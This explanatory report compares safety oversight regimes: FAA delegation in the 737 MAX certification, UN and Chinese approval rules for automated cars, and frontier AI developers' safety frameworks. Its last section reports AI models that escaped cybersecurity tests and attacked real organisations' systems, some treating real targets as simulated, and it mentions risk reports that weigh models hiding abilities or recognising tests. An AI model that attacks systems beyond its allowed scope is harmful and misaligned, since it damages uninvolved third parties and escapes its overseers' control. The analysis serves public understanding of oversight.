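American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency. Under a programme established in 2005, Boeing has a unit of its own employees who check its designs against the rules on the FAA's behalf. The joint review counted about 1,500 people in this unit and 45 people, 24 of them engineers, in the FAA office that oversaw it. That office also handled the approvals that the FAA had not delegated, and it had only two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme.

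The FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the MAX (32 percent) in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the House Transportation Committee. The joint review puts the initial share higher, at about 40 percent of certification plans, but it also found that delegation grew during the project. The FAA at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS but later delegated them to Boeing.

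A delegate who objects to a design may delay an aircraft that their employer wants to sell quickly. On the MAX, an objection could also have cost Boeing money, because the company had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million.

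In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 percent of the delegates who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Delegates with complaints may have been more likely to respond, but the FAA office's interviews also found undue pressure. Boeing's procedures also made it harder to seek help outside the company, because a delegate with a difficult question first had to try to resolve it within the unit.

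Some of the pressure would have remained even if government employees had done all the work. The committee describes cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, including one about lightning protection on the 787.

### What Boeing knew and what reached the FAA

The committee's investigators had an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. These records show how often information about the MAX stayed inside Boeing.

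| Date | Inside Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and calls the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that Boeing shared it |
| June 2013 | Staff plan to present MCAS as part of an existing function, to avoid more certification work and training; a delegate agrees | No evidence that the delegate reported it |
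| March 2016 | Managers approve the redesign; hours later, Boeing asks to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The officials who agreed to the removal did not know about the redesign |
| June 2016 | A delegate raises concerns about false sensor readings and repeated activation | The delegate did not pass them on |
| August 2017 | Boeing finds that an alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors does not work on most MAX aircraft | Boeing did not acknowledge it until after the Lion Air crash |

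The 10-second result appeared in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four delegates knew of it. Boeing said it had no duty to give the FAA these documents, and the committee accepted that the rules did not require Boeing to share the result. A delegate could therefore follow the rules without telling the FAA about the best available evidence on how a pilot might respond.

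The FAA also had trouble using the information it did receive. Boeing spread its description of MCAS across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous model. The agency received only a summary of the hazard assessment, which left out important assumptions and arrived too late to influence the design. The joint review concluded that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

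The NTSB and the joint review both rejected the assumptions about pilots, as the committee did. Readers might discount the committee's harsher judgements about Boeing's motives, because its Democratic staff wrote the report. The committee could not establish, for example, whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the removal of MCAS from the manual.

Accounts differ on whether Boeing broke the certification rules. An FAA office began reviewing MCAS in January 2019. Aviation Week reported that the office's unfinished draft found that Boeing had met every requirement but implied that the assumptions about pilots' reaction times were faulty. But the House Transportation Committee (2020) said in a fact sheet on a reform bill that relying on one sensor contradicted an FAA requirement. If the draft was right, the rules allowed a dangerous design, whereas the committee's account would mean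 that an adequate rule existed and nobody enforced it.

### The case for delegation

Boeing's engineers know its aircraft far better than any outsider could. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a blog post that defends delegation, estimates that Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, while the FAA has about 400 certification engineers. Most aviation authorities delegate some certification work. The joint review considered even extensive delegation compatible with safety, as long as the regulator stays closely involved.

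Defenders also point to aviation's safety record. The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years, and in 2018 it reported that deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation had fallen by 95 percent over two decades. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger death while operating more than 10 million flights a year.

This record shows that delegation is compatible with very safe flying, but it is weaker evidence of how well the FAA checks new designs. It also reflects good maintenance, pilot training and air traffic control, and most flights use designs that have been in service for years. The American figures exclude both MAX crashes because the airlines were foreign, although the FAA had certified the aircraft. The FAA's acting head cited the single death in a speech in May 2019, two months after the second crash.

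The volume of work is a better argument for delegation. If the FAA did everything itself, it would need many more engineers or take much longer to approve each aircraft, including aircraft with safety improvements. The programme was meant to let the FAA delegate the review of familiar, low-risk designs and concentrate on new or critical ones. For that to work, the FAA has to know which designs are new. Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new, partly because a military tanker already had a version of it, and the company presented it as an addition to an existing function.

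### The 2020 act

Congress changed the system with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about the design and possible failures of any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. For critical design features, the FAA may not delegate findings of compliance or the review of safety assessments until it has checked the assumptions about human behaviour. The act also requires the FAA to approve individual delegates, introduces penalties for managers who interfere with them, and requires large manufacturers to adopt safety management systems.

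These provisions address the main failures in the certification of MCAS. Boeing would have had to explain that MCAS relied on one sensor, and an FAA specialist would have had to consider whether pilots could realistically respond within four seconds. But the reforms still depend on the manufacturer understanding its own system, and Teal did not understand MCAS. They also depend on the FAA having enough experts to question what the manufacturer submits.

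The act also set a deadline of December 2022 for certifying new airliners without a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. The FAA had let Boeing leave this system out of the MAX after the company argued that installing it would be impractical and expensive. When two later versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, missed the deadline, Congress exempted them and required other safety improvements instead.

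### Boeing's authority in 2025 and 2026

The MAX returned to service in November 2020 with revised software. The FAA (2022) listed MCAS's reliance on one sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its authority as the first three safety issues in its review. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and cannot move the stabilizer further than a pilot can counteract with the control column.

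Boeing has always kept some of its delegated authority, but the FAA took away its power to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Boeing lost this power for new MAX aircraft in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, the latter because of production defects. Officials tried to restore it in 2023, but the attempt ended after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024. According to View from the Wing, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the officials had no objective criteria for restoring the power and had relied on only three inspections for the 787.

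The FAA then tried delegating more carefully. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's status as a delegated organisation for three years, and from September Boeing and FAA inspectors issued the certificates in alternate weeks. Over eight months, the FAA found that production quality was comparable in Boeing's weeks and its own. On 20 July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft, while the FAA continued its own inspections and audits (FAA, 2026).

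Few regulators test delegation this directly. The result is encouraging, although Boeing knew the FAA was making the comparison and had a strong incentive to be careful. It also provides little information about the failure that caused the crashes, because the danger in MCAS lay in the design itself. An inspector comparing a finished MAX with its approved design in 2018 would have found MCAS working as approved. The inspector might have noticed that the sensor-disagreement alert, which was part of the approved design, was faulty.

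The July decision does not let Boeing approve the MAX 7 or MAX 10 designs itself. In October 2026, Ostrower reported in *Boeing and FAA hold final meeting to clear 737 Max 10* that approval of the MAX 10 could be days away.

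## Approval before sale: the United Nations rules and China's mandatory tests

When the FAA certified the 737 MAX, it relied on Boeing's account of how pilots would react. Regulators of road vehicles must also decide how far to rely on manufacturers as they begin to require approval for automated driving systems. They can set tests that every car must pass, or they can read the manufacturer's safety case and judge whether it is convincing. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted rules that rely mostly on safety cases. China checks each model against detailed national standards, and tightened its control of driver assistance after a fatal crash in 2025.

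### Regulation 157 and the following distance

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) writes technical rules that dozens of countries apply. Its Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, was the first to let authorities approve a car that drives itself while the person behind the wheel does something else. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer within a lane and control the speed. The regulation's text, which Lexploria reproduces, restricts these systems to roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. In January 2023, an amendment raised their maximum speed from 60 km/h to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

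*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) sorts the requirements by how strictly an authority can check them. Specific requirements include a number, so each test has a pass or fail result. For general requirements, such as avoiding all reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, someone must argue which collisions qualify. Soft requirements, such as aiming to keep the car stable in its lane, have no fixed measure.

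The minimum following distance is a specific requirement. It equals the car's speed multiplied by a time gap that grows with speed:

| Speed | Time gap | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 1.2 s | 6.7 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.4 s | 15.6 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 s | 26.7 m |

For speeds in between, the tester interpolates. At 50 km/h the gap is 1.5 seconds, or 20.8 metres. At 60 km/h, a car that settles 25 metres behind another fails, and one at 28 metres passes. If another driver cuts in and shortens the gap, the system must restore it at the next opportunity without braking harshly.

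The regulation also specifies which cut-ins an automated car must handle without a collision. The system must avoid hitting a car that moves into its lane if the time to collision, measured as that car enters the lane, is more than v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. The formula in effect gives the system 0.35 seconds to react and then assumes that it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the automated car is doing 60 km/h and the other car is doing 30 km/h, the closing speed is 8.3 metres per second and the threshold is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres. A collision is then a failure under this clause if the other car enters 10 metres ahead, but not if it enters 8 metres ahead.

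Formulas like these apply equally to all manufacturers and leave little to argue about. They are feasible because a car that keeps to a motorway lane meets only a few kinds of conflict. A robotaxi would need similar formulas for school buses, police hand signals and flooded streets, and nobody has written them. Even for lane-keeping, Regulation 157 also requires an audit of the system's design and reports from the manufacturer.

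### The global rules of June 2026

WP.29 adopted rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules cover every such system from Level 3 up. Countries held two votes on matching requirements because two treaties with different legal effects govern vehicle rules.

UN Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 treaty whose members include the EU countries, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 treaty, which the United States, China and Canada have also joined. This regulation is a template, and each country decides whether and how to put it into national law.

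Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) formally notified governments of the text on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, probably at the end of January 2027. Individual countries can still opt out. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a UN official told the news agency AFP a few manufacturers were ready to apply.

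The template needs no such waiting period, but it has no direct effect on manufacturers. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start a national process for adopting all or part of the text, and to explain in writing if it concludes that it cannot. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) predicts that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations, though the text might influence what American officials regard as good evidence.

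Under both rules, an automated car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The January draft also stated that the car's driving must not cause a collision, but set no numerical performance limits. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March that the rules rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

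### How an approval proceeds

A manufacturer applies to a national approval authority, such as the RDW in the Netherlands or the KBA in Germany. The authority can do the assessment itself or assign parts of it to a technical service, a testing organisation it has designated. *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026) describes the sequence the RDW follows for advanced driver assistance. The new rules for automated driving have the same main parts.

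Assessors begin with the manufacturer's safety management system. According to draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, they must verify that the company has a safety policy covering its structure and the risks of its work, and that there is evidence of commitment to the policy. Uber's self-driving unit, which had no safety plan in 2018, would have failed this check.

They then examine the safety case. For a specific requirement, Op den Camp and de Gelder suggest that the company supply a table of every test and its result, and evidence that the scenarios cover the whole operational design domain. For a general requirement, the company has to identify the foreseeable collisions and show that the car avoids the preventable ones. For a soft requirement, it describes how the car behaves, and the authority can check a sample of the test reports.

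Much of this evidence comes from simulation, so the assessors check the simulator too. The authority can compare simulated runs with the same manoeuvres on a track. Checking the simulator is meant to catch omissions like the one in Boeing's engineering simulator, which left out the force that pilots needed to turn the trim wheel by hand.

Tests on a track and on public roads come next. Gouweleeuw and Mostert call the road part a "Driving Behaviour Exam". A few days of driving cannot cover every hazard, but they can show whether the car behaves as its safety case predicts. If the car brakes half a second later on the track than in simulation, the assessor has reason to doubt thousands of other simulated results too. The authority can demand further demonstrations or tests, and refuse approval if it is still not satisfied.

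After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its cars, investigate safety problems and report serious ones. The authority can withdraw the approval if the cars no longer conform to it. The authority must also review software changes that affect the approved functions, but the extent of that review is in dispute. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed certifying a manufacturer's process for managing AI, which would avoid re-approving each updated model, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This proposal carries some risk, because a routine update introduced Waymo's school bus fault even though the company had a well-developed process.

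### Gaps in the new rules

The central standard, the competent and careful human driver, has no agreed measure. The draft guidance leaves each manufacturer to explain how it interprets the phrase, without favoring any one method. One company might compare its cars with crash statistics, which reflect average drivers, and another with a model of an alert driver, as Waymo does. The average driver is much easier to match. Two authorities could therefore approve cars of quite different quality under the same wording.

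The guidance was still a draft when the forum adopted the rules (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026)). British officials then found that some requirements in Regulation 185 had no matching instructions for the assessor, and that some instructions matched no requirement. An assessor who wants to refuse approval on one of those points may have trouble defending the decision.

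Mutual recognition makes the competence of approval authorities more important. Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for authorities would apply to countries that merely receive approved cars, and Britain replied that they apply only to those that grant approvals. This is reasonable, since otherwise every small country would need its own experts. But it means that the safety of a city's streets may depend on the skill of an office in another country, and a manufacturer can choose where to apply. Manufacturers also pay the technical services they use, so a testing company has an incentive to keep its customers happy, although it is more independent than Boeing's in-house delegates were.

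### The European Union and Britain

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The regulation's recitals list a safety management system, parameters for traffic scenarios, criteria for judging simulation results, and data that manufacturers must report from vehicles in use. At first the rules applied only to vehicles made in small series, at most 1,500 of each type per year.

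Unlike the UN rules, the EU regulation has a footnote giving an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. At an average speed of 50 km/h, that is one death in 500 million kilometres, or about 0.32 per 100 million miles. The American death rate for all driving is about three times as high. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it.

A company can divide such a limit among the scenarios its cars may meet. The risk from one scenario is roughly how often it arises, times the chance that it leads to a crash, times the chance that the crash kills someone. If a car meets a certain kind of cut-in once in 1,000 hours, crashes in one of every 10,000 cut-ins, and one crash in 100 is fatal, the risk is 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, or 1 percent of the limit. But nobody could verify on the road, before approval, that the total risk is within the limit. That would take 30 million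 hours without a death, by the rule that n hours without an event imply a rate of at most 3/n. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need more than eight years.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires official authorisation. The government must set safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for driving offences while the system is in control. The act makes it a crime for the company to withhold information relevant to safety or to give false safety information. Such a duty would have covered Boeing's 10-second simulator result, which American rules did not oblige the company to share. The government planned to bring the full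 scheme into effect in the second half of 2027.

### The Xiaomi crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at a motorway work zone in Anhui province, China, and caught fire. Three university students died. The car had been using Xiaomi's driver-assistance system, which follows a navigation route on motorways while the driver supervises.

Xiaomi published a timeline three days later. The car was travelling at 116 km/h when the system warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car. The driver took over about a second after the warning, and the car hit the barrier between two and four seconds after it. The car's last confirmed speed was about 97 km/h.

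At these speeds, the barrier was roughly 60 to 120 metres away when the warning sounded. A driver who reacts in one second and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 97 metres to stop from 116 km/h. An alert driver could have stopped only if the true interval was near the top of Xiaomi's range. A driver who took two seconds to react would have needed about 129 metres, more than even the longest estimate. Steering around the barrier might have taken less room but would have been hard to do safely at night in a work zone.

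Xiaomi also said the car's automatic emergency braking did not respond to obstacles such as cones and water-filled barriers. As with Ford's BlueCruise, the driver was the main protection against a hazard the system handled poorly, and work zones are common on motorways.

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in about 60 representatives of the car industry on 16 April. It told companies to test driver assistance thoroughly, state its limits clearly and stop exaggerating in advertisements. It also told them to stop trying out unfinished functions on customers, and to update software less often and under closer control. In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s for a software update because the motorway system might not adequately recognise, warn of or handle some extreme situations.

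### What China requires before sale

A carmaker in China cannot sell a model until the ministry has listed it in a catalogue of approved products. Listing requires tests at accredited laboratories, and the SU7 had completed this process. As in the United States, however, the compulsory standards did not require a test of how well a driver-assistance system handles a closed lane, so approval did not show whether the SU7's system could handle one.

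The ministry published a draft of a mandatory standard for Level 2 systems on 17 September 2025. The draft distinguishes systems that work in one lane, systems that can change lanes, and systems that follow a navigation route, like the Xiaomi's. It combines track tests, road tests and a review of the manufacturer's documents, and it requires cars to monitor the driver's hands and gaze. The ministry proposed to apply it to new models from 1 January 2027. Three other mandatory standards, on cybersecurity, software updates and data recorders for automated driving, took effect for new models on 1 January 2026.

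A July 2025 demonstration by the car website Dongchedi illustrates what track tests can reveal. The website drove 36 models with driver assistance through six staged motorway hazards, including a work zone and a crashed car at night. None avoided all six, and two Teslas did best, avoiding five each.

The demonstration also shows why the pass criterion must be chosen carefully. With one run per hazard, a car that avoids a given hazard 70 percent of the time has a 70 percent chance of passing. If it must succeed three times in a row, its chance falls to 0.7³, or 34 percent, while a car that succeeds 99 percent of the time still has a 97 percent chance. Test speed also matters because it determines the braking distance. At a fairly firm 5 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 120 km/h must start braking about 111 metres before the barrier, compared with only 49 metres at 80 km/h. A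 system could therefore pass at 80 km/h and still be unable to handle the speed at which people use it.

The ministry gave its first approvals for Level 3 cars in December 2025, with narrow limits. A Changan model could drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congested traffic on specified roads in Chongqing, and an Arcfox at up to 80 km/h on specified roads in Beijing. In January 2026, China's representative told the UN's working party that the national regulation for automated driving in general builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. China is therefore using fixed tests as a baseline for safety cases, not as a replacement.

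### How manufacturers can game a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the standard example of how a fixed test can be cheated. Their software recognised a laboratory emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position and the pattern of speeds, and it ran the full emissions controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. European authorities had approved these cars before sale, so type approval did not prevent the fraud. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by using portable instruments to measure emissions on ordinary roads. Since 2017, the EU has required road tests of emissions for new models.

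A developer of driving software can make a test useless without cheating like this, by tuning the car to a known scenario. The car may then pass when a dummy steps out at 5 km/h and fail at 7 km/h. Varying the scenario without notice helps prevent this, as does testing on public roads.

Fixed limits can also exclude designs that may be safe. Some newer systems use a single large machine-learning model that turns sensor data directly into steering and braking. Gouweleeuw and Mostert explain that such a system sometimes cannot be bound to specific limits, and that its behaviour is harder to repeat exactly in a test. EU law lets an authority exempt new technology from a rule if the manufacturer proves at least equivalent safety, so the authority assesses the manufacturer's argument instead of applying the fixed rule. The approval is at first valid only in that authority's own country.

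Manufacturers can also game a safety case by selecting the evidence. Outsiders can repeat a track test without the company's help, but readers of a safety case see mostly what the company chose to include. Boeing's summary of its hazard assessment, for example, left out important assumptions. An assessor must know enough to ask for what is missing, and people with that knowledge are scarce and can usually earn more at the companies they would be assessing. A small authority may therefore get more safety from a dozen well-chosen tests than from a safety case of several thousand pages.

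### The American carmakers' objections

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers that sell in the United States, supported adoption of the UN template in comments to NHTSA that February. But it objected to many of the ways American regulators might use the template.

The alliance's best objection is that the standard of a competent and careful human driver defines no baseline and no way to show that a car meets it. Such a standard conflicts with the American requirement that safety standards be objective. The alliance also called the ban on causing collisions unachievable, because sensors can be obscured and other people behave unpredictably. This objection is weaker, because being unable to avoid a collision is different from causing it, although the draft admits that causation is complicated.

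The alliance preferred a standard of "unreasonable risk", which would fit existing American law but is no easier to measure than careful driving. It also opposed detailed rules on safety management systems and simulation, and doubted that outside testers have the technical capacity to assess these cars. If regulators accepted all of these objections, they could not yet set a performance standard, inspect companies' safety processes or rely on independent tests. However, the alliance did ask regulators to develop scenario-based measures, and suggested NHTSA's consumer ratings as a possible starting point. Its objections are therefore a better argument for writing good tests soon than for leaving things as they are.

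The draft would require a car to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it to move, a rule that bears directly on the Cruise crash. The alliance objected that emergency services may take a long time to arrive in parts of the United States, and asked how the rule would work there. A car stuck across a dark rural road is dangerous, but letting it move once remote staff have checked around and under it, much as Koopman proposed after the San Francisco crash, could deal with most rural cases.

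AAMVA (2026), the association of officials who run American state motor vehicle departments, did not share the industry's reservations and supported the draft's emphasis on performance over prescriptive requirements.

### Testing a car as a black box

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a third party judge a car purely by how it drives. The aim is to keep the objectivity of a test without using a short, predictable list of scenarios. The tester would need no access to the software, so a company could not hide a weakness by leaving it out of a document.

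The first part resembles a driving test. To test how the automated car handles a cut-in, the testers vary the gap and the difference in speed, and calculate how hard the car would have to brake. They discard cases that need almost no response and cases where no car could avoid a collision, then sample the rest, more densely where the risk is higher. The car must avoid a collision in every sampled case to be certified for that skill.

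This gives a stated level of confidence from a manageable number of runs, but only because Liu and colleagues assume that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. In their cut-in example, they set the chance of a hidden failure nearby to zero. Software doesn't always behave similarly in similar cases. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses when the cars calculated that they themselves were in the way, a condition that a grid of gaps and speeds would not include.

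The second part estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic. Because dangerous events are rare, the simulator makes selected road users behave badly more often than real ones do, then corrects the estimate for the difference. Suppose a reckless cut-in occurs in one real trip out of a million, and the simulator raises this to one in 1,000. In 10,000 simulated trips it would occur about ten times. If the car crashes in four of them, each crash counts as a thousandth of a crash, and the estimate is 0.004 crashes in 10,000 trips, or four in 10 million. Ordinary simulation would need millions of trips to produce one such crash.

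The correction is mathematically sound, but it removes only the distortion that the testers introduced. The estimate will still be wrong, however many trips the computer runs, if real people in a city behave differently from the simulated ones or if the simulated sensors work better in rain than real ones. The researchers calibrate their traffic to real driving data and crash types to limit this error. The method would be most useful as a check on a safety case. An authority could compare the outside estimate with the company's own and ask about any large difference.

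Liu and colleagues also cite a finding that more than 90 percent of automated vehicles' crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They conclude that tests should cover ordinary driving as well as rare emergencies. That seems right, but the figure does not show that rare situations are less dangerous per mile, because most driving happens in ordinary conditions.

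### Whether approval reduces crashes

No direct evidence yet shows that either design makes automated cars safer. Regulation 185 has not entered into force, and the Chinese ministry proposed that its driver-assistance standard start in 2027 at the earliest. Few cars have the lane-keeping systems that Regulation 157 covers, and drivers have mostly used them in slow traffic, so their crash record could hardly show an effect. The FIA, a federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the UN rules but warned against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology" (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

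Electronic stability control, an older technology, offers some indirect evidence for fixed tests. The American standard tests a car in a sharp steering manoeuvre at 80 km/h. One second after the steering ends, the car must be rotating at no more than 35 percent of its peak rate. NHTSA estimated that the technology would cut single-vehicle crashes by 34 percent for cars and 59 percent for sport utility vehicles. But researchers had measured the benefit of stability control before the rule existed, and the test only ensured that every new car had a working version. Regulators have no equally well-understood device to require for automated driving.

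Comparisons between approval and self-certification are also inconclusive. In 2015 researchers at the University of Michigan and Sweden's Chalmers University compared cars built to European rules, which require type approval, with cars built to American ones. The European cars protected people better in frontal and side crashes, and the American cars did better in rollovers. These differences probably have more to do with what each set of standards tests than with who certifies the cars.

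Waymo has the best crash record of any automated fleet so far, and it achieved that record under American rules without national approval of its driving. This shows that a careful company can have a good record without approval, but it is little evidence of how approval would affect a careless company. Researchers could learn more if countries that apply Regulation 185 published crashes and mileage for each approved system in a form comparable with data on American fleets. The new rules already require manufacturers to report serious events to the authorities, but researchers would also need the distance driven to compare crash rates.

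## Frontier AI agents: company safety frameworks and the first laws

AI agents do not need approval from any American or European authority, unlike automated cars, which will need official approval in countries that apply the UN's new regulation. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, decide for themselves when to release them. Many follow a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities or risks trigger which tests and safeguards. These frameworks have mostly focused on release, but in 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests.

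### From a capability threshold to sign-off

A framework starts from the harms the company fears most, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or speeding up AI research so much that people lose control of it. For each harm, the company sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it considers ordinary precautions inadequate. It then runs evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Testers often switch off the model's safeguards to measure its underlying ability.

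If a model reaches a threshold, the company adds safeguards. Some are classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests or actions. Others protect the model from theft or monitor how the company's own staff use it. Senior managers then decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The blogger thezvi describes the 2026 version in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under this version, the company publishes regular risk reports, and major advances in capability need the agreement of its chief science officer, chief executive, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors.

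Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is structured much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend, rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, and another is that severe undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic lists weaknesses in its argument, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. It also had Claude review the assessment.

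*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, compares Anthropic's report with the one from February. Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, after discovering that a classifier had had a gap for eleven months. Uber had a similar problem in Tempe, where every test car had a camera but hardly anyone watched the recordings. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", but models scored too well on its best tests for the results to distinguish between them.

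### Precise and loose commitments

Anthropic's promise to publish a risk report "every 3-6 months" is precise and easy to check, and the second report came about six months after the first. Its commitment to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public outside review of these reports is much looser. It has no deadline or measure of success, so a company that never obtained a review could still claim to be working towards one. Anthropic has done more than this wording requires, since the nonprofit evaluation group METR has reviewed parts of both reports.

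Neither commitment limits how much risk Anthropic may accept, and the precise one concerns paperwork. thezvi calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments because the company can change it at any time.

Anthropic has substantially changed its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3 dropped a commitment to slow down or stop, regardless of what competitors did, if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included this change in a list of criticisms that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility. Between its two risk reports, the company also amended its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, let the company adjust its requirements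 if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Waymo's Safety Board sets its thresholds before the evaluation. A developer that instead revises a threshold as its models approach it may be improving one that was badly written before the technology existed, but it should at least report the result under both the old and new wording.

### A threshold met on expectation

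Whether a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research depends a lot on interpretation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

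METR had also studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to the research. If the central estimate is right, capabilities advance as much in the six months it might take to build a safeguard as they used to in a year.

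Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported the reply of Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

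On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows either basis.

Acting on a forecast makes sense when safeguards take months to prepare. A carmaker that expected its next software version to cause crashes would act before any happened. But a forecast is harder to audit than a test result, and the company chooses when to make one. By METR's interpretation, Anthropic may have announced the threshold crossing almost four months after it happened.

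### Security tests that reached real organisations

Developers measure a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which testers hide a piece of data in a simulated network and ask the model to retrieve it. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from such a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model.

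The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three cases of Claude models entering the systems of real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January. By the end of July it had managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

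Anthropic's staff assumed that the test machines had no internet connection and told the models so in written instructions. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open, and neither side knew. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic acknowledged that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

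| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four runs | Identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise |
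| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's systems | Stopped after concluding that they were real |

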